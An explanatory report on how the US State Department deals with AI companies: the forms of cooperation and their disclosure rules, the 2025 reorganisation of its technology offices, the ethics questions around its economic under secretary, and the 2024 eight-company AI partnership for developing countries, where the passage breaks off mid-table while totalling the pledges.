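# How the US State Department works with AI companies

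## The State Department, AI companies and the forms their dealings take

The State Department is the US foreign ministry. It runs embassies and consulates, negotiates with other governments and advises the president on foreign policy. Since July 2025 it has also managed much of the foreign aid that a separate agency, USAID, used to handle. AI companies build the AI tools that the department's staff use and the systems that its diplomats urge other governments to buy. They also supply much of the investment that those governments hope to attract.

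Diplomats call this work technology diplomacy, meaning diplomacy about the rules, supply, security and sale of technology. *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2023), written for a Senate hearing by the department's then ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, lists AI, cloud services, data centres, undersea cables, satellites and technical standards among the topics of this diplomacy.

An embassy can give a company practical help, known as commercial diplomacy. Its economic officers know which ministry will decide on a data centre and can arrange a meeting there. The ambassador can speak up for an American bid or host an event where the company meets buyers, and staff can warn the company of a draft law. In a 2009 page for would-be partners, the State Department offered greater credibility, lower risk, access to experts and deeper reach into regions of interest. The credibility may be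 worth most to a young firm, because a minister who ignores a salesperson will usually take an ambassador's call.

The department needs the companies because the US government does not make frontier AI models or the chips that run them. A diplomat who offers a foreign government access to American AI can deliver it only if the owner, such as OpenAI, Google or Nvidia, agrees.

Companies also have knowledge that diplomats lack. Peterson (2021), in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*, reported that Blinken recalled chairing meetings in an earlier post and wanting technologists there just to tell him whether the subject required their expertise. Blinken said the department had opened a Silicon Valley office in those years and sought partnerships with leading institutions. He planned to continue that effort and bring more technical expertise into the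 department.

Fick told the senators that a $15 million government commitment to AI for development had drawn private investment that "far exceeded" it, though he gave no figure for the private share. The idea of drawing on companies for development predates the current AI boom. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance* quotes a 2010 government review that valued companies for their resources, technologies and contacts, and for their ability to operate where the government could not.

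Companies take part because they want access to foreign markets, and some need export licences before they can ship their products. They want the US government to object when another country proposes a digital tax, a rule on where data must be kept or a strict AI law. They also want to sell to governments, including the American one. The State Department can help with all of this but has the final say over little of it.

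### Who controls what in Washington

The Commerce Department holds the two powers that AI exporters care about most. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether a firm may ship advanced chips to a given country. The State Department reviews licence applications alongside the Pentagon and the Energy Department, and can object, but Commerce issues the licence. State does license exports of weapons and other military technology. Commerce also leads on export promotion and posts its own commercial officers to many embassies, so a company that asks an embassy for help may meet a Commerce employee who works under a State Department ambassador. The American AI Exports Program, which backs groups of US firms selling AI systems abroad, is also part of Commerce.

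The White House sets the policy that both departments carry out. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the president signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning packages that range from chips to applications. That month, the administration also released an AI Action Plan of nearly a hundred federal actions, whose aims include leadership in international diplomacy.

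Executive orders bind agencies more than companies. A June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026) makes it US policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector". *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

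The White House also decides what the department calls AI. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that, after a presidential order in September 2026, the department sent a cable in October instructing staff to write "super intelligence" for AI in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged. Only the name changes. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence.

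The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces and makes its own arrangements with foreign militaries. Congress has exempted the Pentagon's non-binding arrangements from the disclosure law that applies to the State Department's.

### Seven forms and their rules

Dealings between the State Department and a company usually take one or more of seven forms, which differ considerably in the obligations they create.

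| Form | Who pays | Competition | What binds the parties | How it ends | What the department must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Each participant, or the co-hosts | No | Nothing | With the event | Nothing, unless the group becomes an advisory committee |
| Non-binding memorandum | Each side covers its own costs | No | Reputation | Either side gives notice | Nothing if all partners are American; often the text if a foreign party joins |
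| Public-private partnership | Both sides, in cash or in kind | No, but a broad search for partners | Usually a memorandum, plus any contract or award made under it | The term runs out or a partner leaves | Data on any federal awards |
| Procurement contract | The department | Yes, with exceptions | An enforceable contract | Completion, or termination by the government | Most tenders, and award data |
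| Cooperative agreement | The department, sometimes with a share from the recipient | The law encourages it | The terms of the award | End of the award period, or termination under its terms | Award data |
| Foreign assistance | The department, from aid appropriations | Depends on the contract or award used | The contract or award | With that contract or award | Spending data |
| Diplomatic advocacy | The department, through salaries | No | Nothing | When officials stop | Nothing |

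**Convening** means bringing people together, for example at a conference, and the rules for it are light. The State Department's *2 FAM 970* (2019), the partnerships chapter of its internal manual, classifies a conference co-hosted with a company as a short-term partnership, which an ambassador or bureau head can approve. In 2024, the department began requiring the full approval process for "high-profile" events. For ordinary events, officials must still research the partner but can skip the other clearances, according to the *Audit of Department of State Administration of Public-Private Partnerships* (2025) by the department's Office of Inspector General.

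Officials may trigger the Federal Advisory Committee Act if they ask a group of companies for joint advice on policy. The law is meant to keep Congress and the public informed of such a group's membership, activities and cost, and members of the public can sue to enforce it. It might apply if eight executives drafted shared recommendations at the department's request, but it would not apply if they only described their products at a dinner.

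**A memorandum of understanding** records what the parties intend to do. Under the manual's model text, it creates no legally binding commitment and obligates no funds, the parties will settle disagreements by negotiating in good faith, and either may leave at any time on written notice.

USAID's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), guidance for the aid agency's staff, warned that corporate legal departments sometimes use the term "memorandum of understanding" for a binding document. It suggested calling such a memorandum a "letter of intent" or "statement of principles" instead where that would help.

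A **public-private partnership** is a working relationship in which both sides contribute to a shared project, and a memorandum normally sets out its terms. Partners can make in-kind contributions, which the auditors describe as goods or services provided instead of money. Donated computing time or free access to a model would fit that description.

To get a partnership approved, a bureau first explains why it would do better with a partner than alone. It searches widely enough to avoid any appearance of favouring one firm, and it obtains a background report on each candidate from the Office of Global Partnerships. Once lawyers have cleared the proposal, the bureau sends it to the Under Secretary for Management. Under the manual, officials may not use a partnership to obtain goods, services or staff, because federal purchasing rules govern those.

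The 2019 text also says the Under Secretary will "generally" refuse certain partners, including firms that are seeking business or help from the office proposing the partnership, firms with major non-routine business before the department, and firms whose interests the responsible official's work could substantially affect. Read literally, these criteria would cover many AI companies. A firm that sells the department software while asking its embassies for help abroad, for example, could meet more than one of them. The word "generally" allows the Under Secretary to approve such a partner anyway.

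State Department OIG auditors checked how well officials had followed these rules in ten partnerships, none of them about AI. They found the initial vetting mostly sound but the later paperwork poor. Of 27 approval memoranda, 18 lacked required information and seven lacked at least one required clearance. For eight of the ten partnerships, the responsible offices could not document that they had managed or monitored the work, and only one partnership had ever had a formal evaluation.

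The auditors also found officials unsure of what counts as a partnership. In 2016 the online home-rental company Airbnb pledged $80,000 a year for three years to help American students study in China under a State Department scholarship programme. The Secretary of State publicly announced the collaboration, though it had not received the partnership approval that the rules required. The bureau in charge later told the auditors that no approval was needed because it was a "contractual" matter between Airbnb and the nonprofit running the scholarships, but the auditors disagreed.

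Partnerships can be funded mostly with public money. The auditors counted 93 that were active between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, with $2.85 billion from the US government and $855 million from partners, a ratio of more than three to one. Those partnerships included HIV programmes and power plants, so the ratio is a poor guide to what an AI partnership would cost. The figures also come from a database that the auditors found incomplete and inaccurate.

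A **procurement contract** is a purchase. In the U.S. Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* requires an agency to use one when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, such as a chatbot for diplomats.

Federal purchasing law requires open competition by default, with exceptions for cases such as urgent need or a single capable supplier. Both sides can enforce a contract, but the government can normally end it for its own convenience, paying for work already done and some closing costs, while a company that stops performing is in breach.

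**A cooperative agreement** transfers money or something else of value to an outside body to carry out a public purpose. Under the U.S. Code, it differs from a grant in that the agency expects to stay substantially involved in the work. The stated purposes of the chapter that defines both are to "maximize" competition for contracts but only to "encourage" it for grants and cooperative agreements. Agreements that provide only a loan, a loan guarantee or insurance, which are the tools government export and development banks use, are neither grants nor cooperative agreements under the chapter.

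Federal awards at least produce records. When the auditors asked for monitoring records, one of the better files they received came from a student-exchange fund run through a cooperative agreement. It contained progress reports, student surveys and outside evaluations, but the auditors still thought it had too little information about the partnership's long-term effectiveness.

**Foreign assistance** is a source of money more than a separate kind of contract. Congress appropriates aid funds, largely under the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, and the department spends them through contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or transfers to international organisations. An AI company can be the contractor, or it can sell to whoever receives the award, in which case its name may not appear in the department's records.

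**Diplomatic advocacy** requires no signed document between the department and the company. An ambassador might urge a minister to choose an American cloud provider, or the department might send a cable instructing embassies to argue against a proposed law. The company makes no payment or commitment in return. When an American firm is bidding for a foreign government's contract, the Commerce Department runs a formal process to decide whether the bid merits official support. There is no comparable application process for objections to a foreign regulation, and the public usually learns of them only when someone leaks the cable.

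### From announcement to payment

The figures given for a programme can differ widely depending on which stage of spending they describe. An official *announces* a sum. Congress *appropriates* money by passing a law that permits the spending, and the Constitution bars the Treasury from paying without such a law. The department *obligates* money when it signs a contract or award that legally commits it to pay. It *disburses* money when it pays, which may be years later.

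Suppose an official announces $100 million for AI projects abroad. Congress appropriates $60 million, the department signs awards worth $20 million, and after a year it has paid out $5 million. An official could truthfully cite any of the four numbers in a press release.

Signing a memorandum commits no public money, even when the press release names a sum, because the State Department's model text makes the department's promises "subject to the availability of appropriations". Private pledges are even harder to track, because a listed company reports its total capital spending but rarely has to disclose how much of a promised investment in a particular country it has made.

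### Which agreements Congress gets to see

Since 2022 the Secretary of State has had to report many non-binding arrangements to Congress. This requirement was added by an amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act, an older law on executive agreements (now 1 U.S.C. § 112b). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* describes the purpose as accountability to Congress and, as far as appropriate, openness to the public.

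The executive branch values these arrangements because they allow cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements". The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) quotes that phrase from a 2025 US submission to a United Nations legal body.

As worded, the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* does not cover a memorandum between the State Department and American AI companies. To be covered, an instrument must involve "foreign governments, international organizations, or foreign entities, including non-state actors". It must also either be likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or be the subject of a written communication to the Secretary from the chair or senior minority member of one of the two foreign affairs committees.

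"Non-state actors" appears there as an example of foreign entities, so a company from California does not qualify. A committee letter would not help, because it replaces only the test of significance, and a foreign party is still required. Such letters do work when there is a foreign party. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used one to request the department's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department submitted the texts the following month.

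A memorandum can qualify if a foreign party signs it, such as one between the department, an American company and a foreign ministry, or one between the department and a foreign chipmaker. The statute does not define "foreign entity", so there is some doubt about whether an American firm's overseas subsidiary counts. The statute also covers instruments "implemented with" a foreign government, and a lawyer could argue that this includes a deal with US companies that the parties carry out alongside a foreign government. The department's regulation, eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), weighs against that argument because it describes these instruments as ones that the United States concludes with foreign participants.

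A binding contract with an American company is not an international agreement either. Under the same regulation, only states, their agencies and intergovernmental organisations can be parties to one, and an arrangement governed only by US law does not qualify.

The Secretary must send the texts of instruments covered by the law to Congress every month and post them on the department's website at least every 120 days. The U.S. Code exempts some texts from posting, including classified ones and those that set the terms of aid under the Foreign Assistance Act. Under the regulation, the department will generally not send Congress statements from groups such as the G20 if they become public within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of March 2026, the published reports ran from October 2023 to October 2025.

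Breaking the regulation does not invalidate an arrangement or give anyone a right to sue, but Congress's auditors must check the department's compliance at least every three years until late 2031. Those checks do not apply to a memorandum with only American companies. A journalist can request the memorandum's text under the Freedom of Information Act, though the department can withhold confidential business information. A congressional committee can ask for the text or subpoena it.

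## How the department's technology offices were built and rearranged, 2021 to 2026

A company that wants a memorandum, a contract or an ambassador's help must first find the right office in the State Department. In 2022 the department gathered much of its technology work into one bureau. In 2025 it split that bureau among several senior officials and put most AI diplomacy under the official responsible for economics.

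### One bureau for cyber and digital policy

The department opened a small cyber office in 2011, attached to the Secretary's staff. By 2019 both the first Trump administration and members of Congress wanted something larger but disagreed on its design. Love-Grayer (2025), in *Cyber Diplomacy*, described the two plans to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The lawmakers wanted one office for cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. The administration wanted a bureau limited to cybersecurity and the security side of new technologies. According to the Arms Control Association, that bureau would have had 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million, and its head would have reported to the under secretary for arms control and international security.

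GAO criticised the administration's plan twice, because officials had not consulted the other agencies that work on cyber diplomacy and had not shown that data or evidence supported their design. The Biden administration consulted those agencies in 2021 and chose a design closer to the lawmakers' proposal.

In an October 2021 speech, *Modernizing American Foreign Policy*, Blinken announced a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy, led by an ambassador-at-large, and a separate special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both would report to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, "for at least the first year", but the plan did not guarantee that the bureau would keep that reporting line afterward.

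The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened on 4 April 2022. In its announcement, the State Department said the bureau would deal with national security, economic opportunity and American values in digital technology. Each of its three policy units took roughly one of these subjects:

- International Cyberspace Security worked with other governments on responses to cyberattacks and on rules for how states should behave online.
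- International Information and Communications Policy covered telecommunications networks, internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy.
- The Office of the Coordinator for Digital Freedom worked on privacy, human rights and access to the internet.

A fourth unit handled strategy and communications and ran the bureau's foreign aid projects.

The bureau was small for such a wide range of responsibilities. The department gave it about $24 million and 108 positions in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024. It relied on diplomats elsewhere for much of its reach, so it created a course for cyber and digital officers and aimed to have a graduate in every embassy by the end of 2024. A bureau official told GAO that more than 250 people had completed the training by March 2025. The department also made knowledge of cyber issues one of the criteria for choosing ambassadors. Recruiting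 specialists was harder, and the bureau's ambassador acknowledged to GAO that it would struggle to compete with private employers.

The department set up the special envoy's office in January 2023 to lead strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The office reported directly to the Secretary, one level higher than Blinken had first planned. Officials in the cyber bureau told GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's where AI policy involved internet governance. Even when its technology offices were most unified, the department had no single office for AI. The cyber bureau's digital freedom unit also covered some of the same ground as the department's human rights bureau.

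Department officials, assessing their own work, told GAO that the new bureau had raised the profile of cyber issues and cut through bureaucracy. GAO had not assessed the bureau's progress on the department's 2024 digital strategy, and Love-Grayer told the subcommittee that it was too early to say whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results. When she testified on 29 April 2025, the next Secretary of State had already announced the bureau's break-up.

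### The 2025 reorganisation

Marco Rubio presented his plan to reorganise the whole department on 22 April 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* reported that the plan would close 132 offices and eliminate about 15% of domestic staff. The cyber bureau would move under the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats would take on cybersecurity and some AI risks. The special envoy's office did not appear on the new organisation chart. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, was acting head of the cyber bureau at the time, as Fick had left in January.

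Layoffs followed on 11 July. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the department had dismissed between nine and 11 people from the cyber bureau, about a tenth of its 2024 positions. The team that managed relations with individual countries and regions lost five of its eight members, including its director. The strategy office lost two people, including a deputy director. The department also dismissed Liesyl Franz, a veteran cyber diplomat who led the work on international cyberspace security, though she could still appeal. It reassigned Bachus as well.

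The department dismissed all five civil servants in the special envoy's office, which coordinated its diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Some Foreign Service officers stayed on, but their future was unclear. Losing the civil servants probably hurt the office more than one would expect from the loss of five people, because Foreign Service officers usually change posts every few years and civil servants provide the continuity.

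Govly's *Restoring Mission Focus* (2026), a summary of a House hearing held the following March, gives a department-wide total of more than 1,300 layoffs and 240 Foreign Service officers on administrative leave.

The table shows where each part of the technology work went, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

| Work | Office before July 2025 | After the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and rules for state behaviour | International Cyberspace Security, in the cyber bureau | Bureau of Emerging Threats |
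| Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | International Information and Communications Policy, in the cyber bureau | Stayed in the cyber bureau, now under the economic under secretary |
| Foreign cyber aid | Strategy, Programs and Communications, in the cyber bureau | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Strategy and communications | Strategy, Programs and Communications, in the cyber bureau | Personal staff of the economic under secretary |
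| Human rights and internet freedom | Coordinator for Digital Freedom, in the cyber bureau | Office effectively closed; many staff went to the under secretary for public diplomacy |
| Strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology | Special envoy's office, reporting to the Secretary | All five civil servants dismissed |

A department spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the offices marked for closure had outlived their purpose, strayed from it or duplicated other offices. GAO's evidence gives some support to the claim of duplication. But the claim that offices had outlived their purpose is hard to apply to one that was two and a half years old and worked on AI.

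### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The security half of the new structure, the Bureau of Emerging Threats, took much longer to appear. Rubio announced it in April 2025, but the department did not formally notify Congress of its creation until 20 March 2026. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* gave the first detailed account of its work. The bureau handles cyberattacks, weapons in space, threats to critical infrastructure and the misuse of technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Officials said it would concentrate on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups.

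Anny Vu, who had recently headed the US embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires, leads the bureau. Its five offices cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* noted that the department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staff numbers, or explained how it would work with other US cyber agencies. That makes it hard to tell whether the bureau replaced the expertise the department lost in 2025 or the department only moved its remaining staff into it.

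The bureau's head reports to the under secretary for arms control and international security. In 2019, the first Trump administration proposed a security-only cyber bureau with the same reporting line. The second Trump administration has in effect revived that design and left the economic side of digital policy elsewhere.

The two bureaus overlap in several places. If hackers disabled a phone network in an allied country, the Office of Cybersecurity would probably lead the diplomatic response, and the Office of Critical Infrastructure Security would have an interest in the network. But the older cyber bureau still has the telecommunications specialists and manages the aid that might help the ally recover. Before 2025, one ambassador supervised all these people. Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) reported a former cyber diplomat's warning that the new bureau might conflict with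 the existing structure.

AI raises a similar problem. An American company might offer an ally a model that is commercially attractive but also good at finding security flaws. Staff under the economic under secretary would have reason to promote the sale, while staff in the Office of Disruptive Technology might see a risk. The two groups answer to different under secretaries, so a disagreement they cannot settle has to go to the deputy secretary or to Rubio.

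### What changed for companies

Before 2025 a technology company could take most digital questions to the cyber bureau, whether about a hacking campaign, a telecommunications standard or a foreign data law. It could also approach the special envoy about AI strategy. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies and other governments had praised this "one-stop shop".

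The right office now depends on what the company wants. The economic under secretary and his staff are the main contacts for a firm that wants to sell or invest abroad or to join an initiative such as Pax Silica, the department's coalition on AI supply chains. The cyber bureau, which is now smaller and also reports to him, deals with technical standards and internet governance. A company worried about state-backed hackers or the misuse of its models would go to Emerging Threats. Companies still need the Commerce Department for an export licence or a place in the American AI Exports Program.

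David Small, a board member at the security company Xcape, told Computer Weekly that security teams should maintain their relationships with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks at home. He also suggested approaching the Office of Disruptive Technology early to tell the government which proposed rules on AI and space equipment were feasible.

Companies seeking deals abroad have gained the most from the change. The department has set up the Commercial Diplomacy Enterprise, which includes its first worldwide database of the deals that embassies are helping with. According to Legis1, each deal has a live entry with updates from embassies and Washington, and there is a process for bringing important cases to senior officials across the government. An AI company whose data centre project has stalled in a foreign ministry could get high-level attention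 faster than before.

Commercial diplomacy, the new priority, "is foreign policy" and not a supporting function, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Young Kim (2026) on a hearing that Kim, a California Republican, had chaired. The executive branch has taken a similar position. In February testimony summarised in Govly's *Advancing National Security through Commercial Diplomacy* (2026), Under Secretary Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica as a way both to secure supply chains and to promote American AI.

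The department now reports its success in dollars. In July 2026 Caleb Orr, the assistant secretary for economic, energy and business affairs, told Congress that the department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for US companies since January 2025. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that figure alongside the Commerce Department's count of $428 billion in deals that its clients had verified during 2025. Both totals cover all industries, and adding them together could count the same deal twice, because the two departments often help with the same deals. "Contributed to" is also a loose standard, because an embassy can contribute to a sale the company would have made anyway.

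### Jacob Helberg and the conflict-of-interest dispute

This arrangement gives the economic under secretary a great deal of influence. Helberg, who holds the post, worked on news policy at Google and later advised the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to governments and armed forces. His job includes promoting American technology companies abroad, which could benefit both of his former employers.

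The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) profiles Helberg, covering his industry affiliations, government experience and ties to the Trump administration. The group scrutinises the movement of people between business and government, and the report's title shows that it is critical of the people it profiles. But a career in industry does not itself break any ethics rule.

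A criminal statute bars federal officials from working on a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they first sell the asset or obtain a waiver or exemption. Under separate standards of conduct, for a year after leaving a company, officials should generally stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless an ethics official authorises them to take part. Senate-confirmed officials such as Helberg must also file public reports of their finances.

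These rules work better for individual deals than for broad policy. If Palantir asked the department to support its bid for a foreign contract, an under secretary who had left the company six months earlier would normally have to step aside. The same official could urge twenty governments to buy American AI, because no particular company is a party to that campaign. The criminal statute can cover decisions focused on a single industry, but only if the official or a close relative still has a financial interest in the outcome.

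There is also a good argument for hiring from industry. Blinken wanted more technologists in the department, which competes with private employers for them. Someone who has worked at Google and Palantir knows how such companies make decisions and whom to call. But an official with that background may too readily treat what the industry wants as the national interest, and neither recusals nor financial disclosures would reveal that.

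The department's partnership rules pose a further difficulty because they generally exclude firms whose interests the responsible official's work could substantially affect. If the economic under secretary is responsible, those firms include almost every large American AI company, whoever holds the post.

### A shortage of people to do the work

The department has expanded its commercial ambitions after cutting its staff. Two House subcommittees examined the problem on 14 July 2026, and Orr and his Commerce Department counterpart, David Fogel, testified. IANS reported that the hearing exposed doubts about whether the two departments had enough staff and clear enough responsibilities for their growing commercial work. The article's summary attributes the staffing concern to officials, although it quotes neither witness on the subject.

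Kim, who chairs one of the subcommittees, said in her opening statement that Commerce's Foreign Commercial Service has only about 200 people and covers roughly a third of US diplomatic posts (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Elsewhere, its work often falls to State Department economic officers "who lack dedicated training". Kim said the results included unclear responsibilities and missed opportunities for American companies.

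Fogel replied that the commercial service's offices nevertheless covered about 95% of the world's economic output. That is more reassuring for a company selling to Germany or Japan than for one trying to build a data centre in a small, poor country, where an economic officer may have to handle the deal along with trade disputes, energy and debt.

In May 2026, Kim introduced the Boost American Business Act as a remedy. It would give commercial training to State Department staff at posts without Commerce officers and create a commercial specialty within the Foreign Service. The department has begun to act before the bill becomes law. Kim told the hearing that Jason Evans, the Under Secretary for Management, had outlined plans to retrain economic officers.

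Training can help an economic officer support a sale, but it will not quickly prepare one to replace someone who has spent years negotiating on cyberattacks or AI. Some Democrats want to bring former staff back. *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a bill that would let Foreign Service officers rejoin without retaking the entrance test if the administration pushed them out. The bill would not cover the civil servants dismissed from the special envoy's office, who belonged to a different personnel system.

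### Does AI diplomacy belong with economics?

Supporters of the new structure argue that it gives AI diplomacy a clear purpose and better access to money. Other governments want chips, data centres and investment, and the economic under secretary deals with the companies that supply them. A diplomat who can help arrange an investment has more to offer than one who brings only a statement of principles. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) makes the related argument that companies will benefit fully from newly opened markets only if State and Commerce work "in lockstep".

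Some also defend the reorganisation on grounds of efficiency. In a June 2026 House debate, according to the Congressional Record, a supporter argued that the department tends to keep offices that served one administration's priorities and then add new ones. The legal journal Just Security criticised Rubio's plan in April 2025 for sidelining human rights, but conceded that folding some standalone offices into larger bureaus could simplify reporting lines and make the offices easier to staff.

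Former officials and outside experts object that the department has demoted cyber diplomacy and separated work that belongs together. The cyber bureau's head used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to an under secretary. When the plan came out, Painter told Cybersecurity Dive that the economic wing was "not a place for hard security issues" and that they would probably get less attention there. Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended the bureau, told Nextgov/FCW that splitting up its work to focus mainly on economics would reduce its authority on national security.

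The department partly answered that objection by moving the security team to the arms control wing. Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, told Computer Weekly that this was "the right instinct" because it treats cyber, AI and space as part of the same discussion as conventional and nuclear weapons. But the move did nothing about the separation. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had warned in April 2025 of "fragmentation and turf battles", and Painter repeated the warning once the details were known.

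Most of these criticisms were predictions, and the record since then is mixed. One person familiar with the cyber bureau said in July 2025 that its work had "ground to a halt", but the department launched Pax Silica five months later, so the economic side evidently kept enough capacity for a major initiative. On the security side, the new bureau did not formally launch until eight months after the layoffs, while cyber threats persisted.

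Human rights work has fared worst. Security has a new bureau and economics has a powerful under secretary, but the digital freedom office has effectively closed, and Rubio's plan abolished the position of under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights. Fewer senior officials are now responsible for objecting when the department promotes an American AI system to a government that might use it for surveillance.

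Congress may write the economic side of this structure into law. On 8 June 2026 the House passed the PROFIT Act, sponsored by Kim, whose office said it would equip diplomats "not just to engage, but to compete and win" (Office of Congresswoman Young Kim, 2026). Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the economic under secretary would have to develop international policies on emerging technologies and promote standards for them that help US economic growth. An assistant secretary would have to make sure that American companies' concerns are "integrated into United States foreign policy".

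The bill would also put the under secretary in charge of the department's International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, for which the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $500 million over five years. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kim, 2026), offered ten days after the House vote, would add nearly the same text to a larger bill. That version would let the under secretary hire civil servants without the usual competitive procedures for four years. It would also reserve most office director jobs under him for civil servants, which could help the department keep specialists who would otherwise rotate away.

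The bill began as a partisan measure. Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 5248* (2025) records a 28–22 committee vote in September 2025 on a version with a title that would have created a Bureau of Commercial Diplomacy. The House later passed an amended text without that title by voice vote. wtfvote.us' *PROFIT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Foreign Relations Committee on 9 June 2026.

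The PROFIT Act has no section on the cyber bureau or the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Congress had already set out the cyber bureau's responsibilities in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, and Painter argued that Rubio's plan did "the opposite of what was mandated" in that act. The PROFIT Act would strengthen the economic under secretary's legal position but would not settle that dispute.

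## The 2024 partnership with eight AI companies for developing countries

On 23 September 2024, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partnership aimed to help developing countries use AI for goals such as better health care, farming and education. In the launch speech, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (2024), Blinken said the department and the companies were together committing more than $100 million.

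Fick had explained the department's motive a month earlier. He told The Washington Times (2024) that he expected "massive and well-funded backlash" from developing countries if they did not immediately get a fair share of AI's benefits. The administration thought it could rely on companies to spread access while keeping the most advanced technology from hostile users. It planned to focus on uses that few governments would dispute, such as weather forecasting and medical diagnosis.

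### A memorandum with three aims

The partnership took the form of a memorandum of understanding (MOU). The U.S. Department of State's launch fact sheet, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), mentions the memorandum only in its entry on Google, which promised money for the aims of "the MOU signed today". The department does not appear to have published the text, so it is unclear whether all eight companies signed the same document. The law does not require publication when every partner is American. If the text followed the department's model, it did not oblige anyone to pay, and any company could leave by giving written notice.

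Blinken listed three aims:

- **Compute** is the processing power that AI needs. The partners would offer developers in poorer countries AI models, open-source tools and credits, which work like vouchers for a company's cloud or models.
- **Capacity** meant training people to use AI and adapt it to local needs.
- **Context** meant building datasets on local languages and conditions, including those of Indigenous peoples.

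An example from the Gates Foundation shows why context matters. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* the foundation's warning that a model with poor language data could mistranslate a pregnant woman in Malawi. If she said that her water had broken, the model might translate this into English as "thrown away water".

### What each company promised

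The table lists the main pledges in the fact sheet.

| Company | Main pledge | Type of help | New or existing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits; free AI training for 2 million more people by 2025 | Credits, training | Credits for the partnership; earlier training commitment |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million of access to its Claude models for government projects | Models | For the partnership |
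| Google | $10 million for the memorandum's aims; a $120 million training fund; $275 million in other funding | Funding, training | Both larger sums already public |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028; AI training for 2 million people by 2026 | Services, training | Existing programmes, one of them extended in 2024 |
| Meta | More than $10 million for open-source AI in 2024 and 2025 | Grants, training, advertising credits | Announced at the launch as a worldwide programme |
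| Microsoft | More than $12 billion for data centres, connectivity and training in 2024 and 2025 | Investment, training | Part of its wider expansion |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Training | For the partnership |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in model credits, with technical guidance | Models, training | New, through its OpenAI Academy |

Little of this was cash that a ministry or charity could spend freely. Companies normally value credits at the price they charge customers, so donating $1 million in credits costs them less than that, and credits that nobody uses cost them almost nothing. Recipients can spend the credits only on the donor's services. The credits may still be very useful to a small health charity that needs a model and could not otherwise afford one.

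The partners' announcements also differed from the department's. Berry, in *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, put Nvidia's training at about $10 million in total, while the department had said $10 million a year. The post also listed Apple as a member, which the department did not. OpenAI (2024) announced its academy on the day of the launch but did not mention the partnership.

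### Testing the $100 million

Neither the speech nor the fact sheet breaks down the headline figure. As Blinken worded it, the figure includes the department's own money, and the total depends heavily on which pledges one adds to that. The running totals below start with the pledges that the fact sheet ties most closely to the partnership.

| Pledges in the count | Approximate running total |
|---|---|
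| Amazon's credits, Anthropic's model access, Google's $10 million and one year of Nvidia's training | $31 million |
| Plus Meta's programme and OpenAI's credits | $42 million |
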